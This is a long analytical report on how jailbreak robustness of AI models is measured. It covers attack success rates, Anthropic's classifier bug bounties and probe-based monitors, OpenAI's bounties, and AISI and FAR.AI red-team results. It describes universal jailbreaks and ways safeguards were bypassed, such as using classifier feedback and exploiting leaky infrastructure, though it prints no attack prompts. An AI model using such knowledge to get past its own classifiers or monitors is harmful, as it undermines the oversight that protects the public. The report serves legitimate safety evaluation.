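| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
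|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% (Astra, OpenAI's indirect test) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, 2026 competition) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% (illustration) | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2026 competition) | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of any success in 100 independent attempts below 1 percent, the attack success rate would have to be about one in 10,000 per attempt. OpenAI reports roughly that rate for Astra in one automated test, in which users tried to override higher-priority instructions.

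Published work consistently finds that success rises with repeated sampling, and the rise can be steep when the attacker starts with effective attacks. The organisers of the 2025 competition selected 4,700 attacks that had already worked and ran them against 19 models, including some that hadn't taken part. A single query produced a violation for 20 to 60 percent of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure was nearly 100 percent for most models. A beginner without a library of proven attacks would presumably need more tries.

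Real attempts aren't independent, however, so the formula can be badly wrong. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports results for an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adapts to the model's responses. Against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, it succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38 percent after ten, which is close, but 99 percent after a hundred. The attacker probably succeeds quickly on some tasks and almost never on others, as with the requests to Llama 2 that Chouldechova and colleagues repeated. When the same attacker targeted Opus 4.5 on computer-use tasks, with the model reasoning at length before it acted, the success rate was zero.

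The formula leaves out learning, though an attacker who finds out why one attempt failed can make the next one better. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model grew roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so participants as a group weren't running out of weaknesses to find or getting noticeably faster at finding them. This result combines people of very different skill who moved between models and scenarios, so it doesn't show how quickly one determined expert would improve.

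### When can we compare two success rates?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. In their medical analogy, nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. The second, measurement validity, is that each test accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to.

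Comparing the 12.7 percent from the first agent competition with the 3.2 percent from the second breaks the first condition. So does quoting a single success rate for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. The rate per attempt against that model was 0.5 percent in the 2026 competition and 4.7 percent with Gray Swan's automated attacker in coding environments, a ninefold difference. The attackers and tasks were different, and a success rate depends on both. Reporting the number of attempts is necessary for comparing two results, but not sufficient.

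The second condition can fail because of the choice of questions. One benchmark that Chouldechova and colleagues examined had ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities. Attacks succeeded on more than 80 percent of them, and the benchmark's creators concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially vulnerable in this area. But answering would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Answering an acceptable question is not a safety failure, so a good part of that 80 percent may not represent failures.

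Grading errors can also distort measured attack success rates, particularly when lenient graders count useless answers. In one published study, the automated grader marked replies containing only placeholder symbols as harmful until the researchers filtered them out. Another study found that two different graders often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for compliance, which would have made the model look less safe than it was. This rarely happened with other models. Even a detailed rubric can produce misleading scores. In Anthropic's first bounty, some answers scored well because they were very long and touched on many topics, and Sharma and colleagues think that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than an unguarded model's.

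Because equal overall accuracy can hide opposite errors, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers publish the grader's accuracy separately for each model and each attack method. Few studies do this, so most of the rates in this section have an unknown grading error on top of their sampling error, and differences of a few percentage points between studies aren't worth interpreting. These errors are much less likely to explain the gap between 86 and 4.4 percent, which comes from a single test with the same prompts and the same grader.

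### When an attack makes the model worse

An attacker may get an answer that is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent correctly under normal conditions. Its accuracy fell to 32.3 percent with one attack that had worked against the older classifiers and to 49 percent with another.

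Guessing would score 25 percent on these four-option questions. The first attack left the model with about 15 percent of its normal advantage over guessing, and the second left it with about half. A success rate that ignores this loss overstates what the attacker gains, especially when the attacker is a non-expert who can't tell which answers are wrong. Cunningham and colleagues worry more about the difference between the two attacks, because it suggests that someone could find a third that does less damage to the model's abilities.

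Attacks that only have to get past refusal training may reduce a model's accuracy only slightly. In its 2024 test, AISI asked the models harmless science questions before and after applying its basic attacks, and saw no substantial drop in correct answers. The two attacks in the Cunningham paper had to hide harmful material from classifiers as well as overcome the model's training, which may explain the model's loss of accuracy.

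## What did bug bounties on constitutional classifiers find?

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Participants in Anthropic's bounties on constitutional classifiers have found at least six universal jailbreaks. They found none in the first prototype or in the two newest designs that Anthropic has described in detail, although experts working outside the bounty broke one of those two designs.

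### The prototype

Anthropic ran the first of these bounties over two months with HackerOne, which organises such programmes. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, most of whom had tried to jailbreak models before. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries, of which the classifiers blocked at least three.

Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many answers had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. It explained the system's architecture to participants and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had passed and let them resubmit once.

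Participants sent in 113 reports, and 85 remained after Anthropic removed the invalid, off-topic and superseded ones. No report answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, but none matched the unguarded model's full detail on more than five. With all their reports combined, the best participant matched it on six.

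The count of zero universal jailbreaks depends a lot on the hardest questions. More than 30 reports included answers to the easiest question, and only four included answers to the hardest. Since a universal jailbreak had to work on all ten questions, a single very resistant one could have kept the count at zero.

One report seemed to contain answers to every question. Anthropic traced this to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the classifiers. That's reasonable for judging the classifiers alone, but an attacker who gets the answer benefits whichever part of the system failed. Cunningham and colleagues later listed reliable infrastructure among the security requirements for such a system, because they had also seen software bugs act as jailbreaks.

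Sharma and colleagues used usage logs to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours per active participant. They divided time into equal blocks and counted a participant as working during any block with at least one query. They chose the block length that best fitted the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so Anthropic's usual description, "over 3,000 hours", is cautious. Participants may have overstated their hours in the survey, in which case the whole interval is too high.

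Sharma and colleagues also measured what each classifier added, using a sample of bounty prompts that succeeded 14 percent of the time against refusal training alone. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 percent, so the output classifier caught roughly three quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had missed. But the prototype blocked nearly half of all traffic, which makes attacks much easier to stop.

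### The 4.4 percent figure

To make the system usable, Anthropic added many more kinds of harmless content to its written rules, reset the score thresholds, and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. This version cut the attack success rate in the automated chemical-weapons test from 86 to 4.4 percent, which means its classifiers stopped about 95 percent of the attacks that got past refusal training. No single technique in the test got answers to all ten questions.

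The improved design used 23.7 percent more computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic measured on a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase, about 19 conversations, wasn't statistically significant, but it was more noticeable for people asking about chemistry. The refusal rate also depends on the classifiers' rules. When Sharma and colleagues trained the improved design on the bounty's broader set of weapons topics, it refused about 1.74 percent of Claude.ai traffic.

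The 4.4 percent figure is good evidence that the classifiers recognise many kinds of attack, including some they weren't trained on. It's weaker evidence about how they would hold up against someone who keeps trying, because the prompts were fixed and a person can change approach after a failure. Anthropic next tested the classifiers against people who could keep trying.

### The public challenge of February 2025

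From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by constitutional classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its results chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count probably leaves out anyone who never passed it.

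Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and substantially rework the attack for some other questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the remaining two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

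A language model decided who passed each level, and it made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, including about 10 percent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26 percent of submissions. Most people affected submitted again, and Anthropic regraded the work of the two participants who had passed seven levels but not the eighth. Grading errors therefore probably didn't change the number of winners.

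This system was broken after about 3,700 hours, while the prototype had withstood about 4,720. The prototype refused far more, which probably explains part of the difference. But the challenge also had two fewer questions, admitted people who might not have passed the first bounty's screening, and graded answers automatically during the attack. The two programmes differ in too many ways to separate these effects.

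Anthropic argues that the automatic grader made the challenge easier than a real attack, because a criminal could check an answer only by following its instructions. This is convincing when the criminal is not an expert, but a trained chemist could presumably spot many bad answers by reading them.

### How Constitutional Classifiers++ works

Anthropic's next bounties were invitation-only. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated classifier system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved the participants to Claude Opus 4 later that month (Anthropic, 2025). Cunningham and colleagues published results for both models in January 2026, along with a redesigned system called Constitutional Classifiers++.

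The original system's two classifiers judged the user's input and the model's output separately, and testers had found attacks in which the harm was hard to see without reading both. The redesign addressed this with an **exchange classifier**, which reads them together. It checks the prompt first, then keeps scoring the answer in the context of that prompt while the model writes. Anthropic used its existing input classifier for this, without special training. Compute use rose by half because a larger model now had to read every answer.

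A two-stage cascade brought compute use back down. A classifier about a third the size of the main one screens all traffic and passes on only what it flags as suspicious, which was about 10 percent of traffic. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone. The first stage still accounted for about 77 percent of the remaining compute because it screened all traffic.

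The last step was to replace the first stage with a **linear probe**, which works from the numbers that the guarded model already computes at each token, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

$$p_t=\sigma\left(W^{\top}\psi_t+b\right)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma models to illustrate how little extra computation this takes. A probe on the larger model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

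Training the probe was harder because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge an answer before it's finished. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training would push the probe to rate that paragraph as 50 percent likely to be harmful, even though it's harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could rate the shared opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't stop an answer. The probe performed best with both changes.

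In the final system, the second stage is a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the combined score weights the probe at 55 percent and the classifier at 45 percent. Averaging helps because the two detectors tend to miss different attacks. On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, their scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, and the combination missed fewer attacks than either detector alone. The researchers chose the best mix using the same exchanges they tested on, which slightly overstates the benefit, though an equal mix did nearly as well.

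Aircraft designers want independent layers for the same reason, but the probe and the classifiers are only partly independent. Anthropic trained the probe on a subset of the exchanges it used to train the classifiers, so a kind of attack missing from that data could get past both.

### Do the four discovery rates show an improvement?

Cunningham and colleagues report bounty results for four systems. The first, which they call the last generation, is their rebuilt version of the original two-classifier design. Their main measure is the vulnerability discovery rate, which counts high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counts as high-risk if it answers more than five of the eight target questions at the half-detail standard. A universal jailbreak has to answer all eight.

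| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 4 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 1 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Production-grade (with probe) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0 | 3.5 |

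The cost saving is large and easy to verify, but the gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the production-grade system were no better than the last generation, we would expect about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with roughly a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The evidence is stronger if we pool the three newer systems, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all four systems were equally robust, a result this favourable to the newer ones would occur slightly less than 5 percent of the time.

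Both calculations assume that the queries are comparable, which isn't quite true. The last-generation classifiers guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production-grade system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 matters little, because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

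The rules of the bounty also changed before participants attacked the last two systems. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on, along with the grading checklists. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid 5 percent extra for each answer at least 75 percent as detailed as an unguarded model's. These changes should have made serious bypasses easier to find or more rewarding to look for, which makes the lower rates more impressive.

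Other changes could have lowered the rate without any improvement in the classifiers. Anthropic cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so someone whose attack worked on six of the eight might not have reported it. Anthropic also stopped charging queries against a limited credit, so people may have sent more queries per discovery.

Some participants seemed to be using their free access for ordinary work, so Anthropic counted queries only from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5 percent of the time. That cutoff is a sensible judgement, but a different one would have changed the query count and therefore the rates.

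The time participants needed to find vulnerabilities didn't rise steadily across the four systems. The four universal jailbreaks of the last-generation system took an average of 27 hours each by the finders' own reports, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade took 33 hours on average, and the only one in the production-grade system took 30. Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the minimum tends to fall as people find more vulnerabilities, and the production-grade system had just one. They also caution that their time measures depend heavily on how much red-teaming each system received.

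Bounty participants sent the two-stage cascade 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. The most important qualification, given in a footnote, is that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in the cascade, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result alone could therefore have misled readers into thinking that universal jailbreaks were out of reach for a determined attacker.

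The paper gives no corresponding result for experts attacking the production-grade system. Anthropic's summary said that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak of that system. Given what happened with the cascade, this seems best read as applying only to the roughly 1,700 hours of bounty work.

### Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's biology bounties

Anthropic ran another external bug bounty before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* quotes the company as saying that over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreaks, and that outside red-teaming organisations then found none either.

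One thousand hours is fairly short by the standards of the earlier programmes. Participants in the 2025 public challenge together spent about 530 hours a day on average, and the first to finish did so on the sixth day. If effort was spread evenly over the week, a challenge that stopped at 1,000 hours would have ended on the second day with no jailbreaks reported.

Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5 and posted screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic replied that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information. Anthropic also argued that getting the model to continue after a refusal doesn't defeat the classifiers, which work separately. If Anthropic is right about the contents, this wasn't a universal jailbreak as its bounties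 define the term. But the company was judging a claim against its own product, and outsiders had no agreed scale to settle the dispute. Later that month, Amazon researchers reported the cybersecurity bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension.

OpenAI has run biology bounties since 2025. Its *Bio Bug Bounty*, for ChatGPT agent, offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the agent to answer all ten biological and chemical questions from a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team to do this with several prompts. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* kept the ten questions and the prizes, and added a requirement that the prompt not trigger moderation. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

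OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the results of any of these programmes, including how many people took part, how many hours they spent or queries they made, and whether anyone won the main prize. The GPT-5.5 terms put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement, so participants can't publish them either. There are good reasons to keep a working biological jailbreak secret, but they don't apply to the number of people who tried. The programmes may well help OpenAI fix weaknesses, but without such figures outsiders can learn almost nothing from them about how robust its models are. Even the doubled reward is ambiguous, since OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had won or because it wanted more applicants.

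### What does a bounty sample?

A bounty measures how one group of people did under one set of rules. Using the result to predict what real attackers will do requires some idea of how the two groups differ, because some differences make real attackers more likely to succeed than the bounty participants and others make them less likely to.

Bounty entrants are a selected group. For the prototype bounty, Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus score applicants from 1 to 5 on effort, skill and ethics, and admitted those with high scores. OpenAI invites trusted biology red-teamers and vets new applicants. Screening for ethics makes sense when a winning entry is a way to get weapons information, but it excludes the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Most of those people are probably worse at jailbreaking than a full-time bounty hunter. A few, such as teams working for a government, could be much better,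 and the experts who broke the two-stage cascade show how much a small number of skilled people can change the result.

Pay affects how hard entrants try. The prototype bounty paid $95,000, almost $3,000 of it for answering surveys. The rest comes to about $20 an hour over 4,720 hours. The public challenge averaged about $15 an hour, but all of the money went to four winners, and Anthropic didn't announce any prizes until the third day. A skilled security researcher can earn more elsewhere with less risk of getting nothing. Criminals may have more to gain. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as expecting people who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to get around Fable 5's safeguards.

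The first bounty's payment rules also gave participants no financial reason to improve an answer once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's, because it earned as much as a complete one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The later bounties partly addressed this by paying a bonus for more detailed answers.

Participants usually know more than a real attacker would. Anthropic told them how the system was built, which answers had passed and, in the later bounties, what the grading checklists for practice questions looked like. This information helps them find weaknesses faster and makes a bounty a harder test than ordinary misuse. It also encourages them to target the grader, which Sharma and colleagues came to see as the weakest part of the first bounty.

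Perhaps the largest difference is that a company monitoring a commercial product can respond to failed attempts by closing the attacker's account or updating the safeguards. During the public challenge, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could keep working on the same target. An attacker who needs thousands of blocked queries to find a jailbreak would have a much harder time on a monitored service, unless they could spread the queries over many accounts. OpenAI's bounty comes somewhat closer to those conditions because the winning prompt must not trigger moderation, but this rule doesn't limit the failed attempts that led to that prompt.

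Bounties also miss weaknesses that people find outside them. OpenAI's public *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks and refers researchers to the private campaigns. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that the programme also excludes general content-policy bypasses with no safety impact. Someone who finds a biological jailbreak by accident would therefore have to apply to a private programme to be paid for it. Anthropic has accepted reports of universal biological jailbreaks found on social media and public forums, which should catch some of these cases, but only after someone has made the jailbreak public.

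## What do independent red teams find in the best-defended models?

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. It reports that these attacks extracted forbidden information nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. Bounty participants spent thousands of hours on some of Anthropic's classifiers without finding such a jailbreak. But AISI's testers are specialists, and developers often show them parts of a system that ordinary users can't see.

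In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI had jailbroken the model in every round of testing before its launch.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

In December 2025 AISI published how long an expert took to break the biological-misuse safeguards of two leading AI systems. The expert broke the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required the expert to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well, so the better safeguards slowed the attacker down but didn't make the model comply less often afterwards. The compliance rate doesn't measure whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

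Each timing comes from a single search, so it partly reflects luck. If jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant rate, a search that succeeds after seven hours gives a 90 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 140 hours for the average search time. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because if the two systems were equally hard to jailbreak, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2 percent of the time.

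The choice of systems is a bigger problem for reading a trend into these numbers. AISI picked the pair to illustrate progress, and expecting another fortyfold gain every six months would be a mistake. The same report describes other recent systems that basic, widely available jailbreaks could still break. AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much work developers put into building and testing defences, and to which systems they choose to give the best defences.

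Capability matters much less. Using attacks from the 2025 agent competition, AISI found that models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their robustness ($R^2=0.097$). A more capable model can be easier to attack if the classifier monitoring it hasn't improved at the same pace.

### Why biology is better defended than cybersecurity

AISI finds jailbreaks much more easily for other kinds of harm than for biology, even in the same model. Developers may build some safeguards, such as extra classifiers, for a single kind of harm. Biology is also easier to defend because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask the dangerous questions, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. By contrast, security teams routinely look for flaws in software, so a developer that refused all requests for help with it would lose many honest customers.

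Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) fit this explanation. On sets of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity cases, so it missed almost four times as large a share in cybersecurity. Part of the difference may come from how hard each set was.

Safeguard coverage can be uneven within biology too. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak while refusing others in the same category.

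### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI's published tests in 2026 have focused more on cybersecurity. In February, AISI reported an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In the spring, it tested GPT-5.5, then one of the strongest models available for cyber tasks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, expert red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns.

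The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration issue prevented AISI from verifying the final version. We therefore know that the earlier safeguards failed, but not whether the final ones would have held.

OpenAI put much more effort into testing GPT-5.6, a family of models whose most capable member is Sol. Before the launch in July 2026, it used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about 80 years of work for a single Nvidia A100 chip or its equivalent.

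OpenAI tested the best attack from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the attacker has to get past the safeguards over hundreds of steps. The results show how much the attack damaged the model's abilities and how much the safeguards stopped:

| Conditions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards on | 10.0% |
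| Jailbreak, improved safeguards on | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, unlike the two attacks on Claude Opus 4, which lowered that model's accuracy on science questions. The original safeguards blocked most tasks but still let the attacker complete one in ten. The final rate of zero was measured after a patch and covers only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about.

OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming organisations, which worked for more than a month from 3 June. It says it addressed everything they found before launch, but doesn't report the number or severity of the findings.

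AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and reported jailbreaks to OpenAI, which then improved the system. In every round up to the launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also did not appear to reduce its performance on public benchmarks.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of rounds or the time each one took. A rise from two hours in the first round to twenty in the last would suggest that the fixes were working, while a steady two hours would suggest that many similar weaknesses remained for AISI to find. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks by launch, but AISI expected further testing to find more like them.

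AISI's jailbreaks continued to work throughout long tasks, which complicates part of OpenAI's reasoning about risk. Like Anthropic, OpenAI worries less about narrow jailbreaks, since a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns and each turn might need a new jailbreak. That argument seems sound, but against an attacker with a jailbreak like AISI's, OpenAI has to rely more on other barriers, such as suspending accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

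OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models, and acknowledges that they get in the way of some legitimate users. Expert testers with good access still got through the GPT-5.6 safeguards in hours.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI strengthened both the model's own training and the surrounding safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The change was much larger for attacks seeking high-risk biological help, of which Astra refused 97.3 percent and Sol only 5.8 percent. Both results come from the test whose prompts targeted older GPT models, so they exaggerate the improvement by an unknown amount.

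With the safeguards in place, previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced qualifying results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. It estimates that one part of this search used 200,000 GPU-hours. That is less than the 700,000 for GPT-5.6, but the two totals don't show which model faced the harder test. The 200,000 figure covers only part of the programme and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its newer attackers find more with the same amount of computing.

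Four private organisations also attacked Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to make the model break OpenAI's policies while leaving its abilities largely intact. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had initially screened attacks by whether they produced forbidden output on several examples, then used longer tests of ability to decide which ones mattered most. An attack that produced forbidden output but made Astra much less capable might therefore have passed the initial GPT-5.6 screen without meeting the Astra criteria.

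OpenAI's account of the jailbreak testing for Astra covers its own searches and those by the four private organisations and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. It doesn't include a round by AISI, the team that had repeatedly broken GPT-5.6. AISI did publish a study of Astra on 28 September, but it tested whether the model would carry out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. The private teams found nothing, which is encouraging, but the result would be more convincing if AISI had tried too.

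SecureBio measured how often the safeguarded model refused requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Astra refused 82.9 percent, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered the rest, about one in six, but this isn't a rate of dangerous failures, because SecureBio noted when it tested Sol that such answers can vary a lot in how risky they are. The share of harmless requests wrongly refused rose from 1 to 4.7 percent.

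### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI attacked models from four developers under identical conditions, whereas developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, on tests they designed themselves. The attacks covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into components, recombined these automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts. From the results, it estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in each model, using its three-quarters definition.

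| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58, or $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Over $14,000; none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Over $14,000; none found |

FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against Grok and Gemini. Some used components that a person could find in about fifteen minutes with an ordinary web search. The difference between the best and worst models is so large that small changes to the test probably wouldn't reverse the ranking. These models were on sale in the same month, so the state of the technology can't explain why some were so easy to jailbreak.

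*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that its dollar figures measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools, not its market price. The figures also assume a low-effort attacker. When people with jailbreaking expertise guided the attacks, they found around ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. FAR.AI tested a representative set of attacks and deliberately held some back. It therefore describes a good result as a floor and doesn't certify any model as secure.

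GPT-5.6 Sol's strong result against FAR.AI's attacks probably depended heavily on its classifiers. With them switched off, the model refused only 5.8 percent of OpenAI's high-risk biology attacks. OpenAI used different attacks and grading from FAR.AI, so comparing the two results doesn't measure how much the classifiers contributed, but refusal training that weak seems unlikely to have held up alone.

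Claude Fable 5 protects against cyber misuse differently. When its classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. An attacker who got harmful help this way would gain only what the weaker model could offer. A test that counts harmful answers without measuring how much they would help an attacker would miss this benefit.

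### How FAR.AI and AISI can both be right about GPT-5.6

The most obvious difference between the two tests is access. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of the model that checks for unsafe answers, along with the exact wording of its policies. AISI also saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. FAR.AI's prices are meant to apply to an attacker who has its toolkit but not this view of the defences.

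Feedback can make a working attack much easier to find. Suppose an attack has to get past three checks, and only one of 20 variations works for each check. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack succeeded will need about 4,000 tries on average to find the right one of 8,000 combinations. An attacker who can see which check blocked each attempt can solve the checks one at a time, in about 30 tries. Real safeguards aren't this simple, but a tester who can see the classifiers' labels has a similar advantage.

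For earlier tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI even more access, including unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. OpenAI also disabled some mitigations and enforcement so that AISI could probe parts of the system separately. A test run this way wouldn't include the time an ordinary attacker might lose to a suspended account.

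OpenAI emphasises that real attackers don't have such access, so AISI's hours are not a good estimate of the time a criminal would need. This is a weaker reason to dismiss the jailbreaks themselves, because access mostly affects how long it takes to find one. If someone leaked a working jailbreak, a person with an ordinary account might be able to use it until OpenAI fixed the weakness.

The testers also differ in skill and method. FAR.AI mostly recombined known techniques, whereas AISI's experts can invent new ones, as they did in the seven-hour test. Classifiers trained to recognise every known technique could still miss a new one. FAR.AI's zero is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol resists low-effort, familiar attacks, but much weaker evidence about what an inventive expert could do.

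If an expert charges $500 an hour and needs ten hours to break GPT-5.6, the labour costs $5,000, well below FAR.AI's $14,000. The $14,000 is therefore a lower bound for one automated method, not for every attacker, since an expert may have a cheaper one. The $5,000 leaves out the years of practice behind those ten hours and the privileged access, which a criminal can't simply buy.

Finally, the two teams had different targets. AISI looked for jailbreaks that would keep working through long cyber tasks, while FAR.AI counted successes on harmful requests across several domains. AISI also attacked versions of GPT-5.6 from before the launch. FAR.AI published its results 20 days after the launch, so it presumably tested a system that already included the fixes for AISI's jailbreaks. Those fixes may have stopped some of FAR.AI's attacks too, but they probably don't explain the whole difference,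 because AISI had kept finding new jailbreaks after each set of improvements.

### When attackers can choose another model

FAR.AI argues that the security of the whole field depends heavily on its weakest widely available models. If Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, the user can try Grok 4.5. In response, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which defines attacks that any leading model should withstand. It includes only attacks that at least some developers already defend against in their products. A model that fails therefore lacks protection that competitors provide, though one that passes may still be insecure.

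FAR.AI bases its standard on what existing products achieve, as British regulators did when they certified Concorde, rather than on how much harm would be acceptable. This makes the standard practical, because developers can't object that it's technically impossible, but it can only be as demanding as current defences allow. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models most need further testing.

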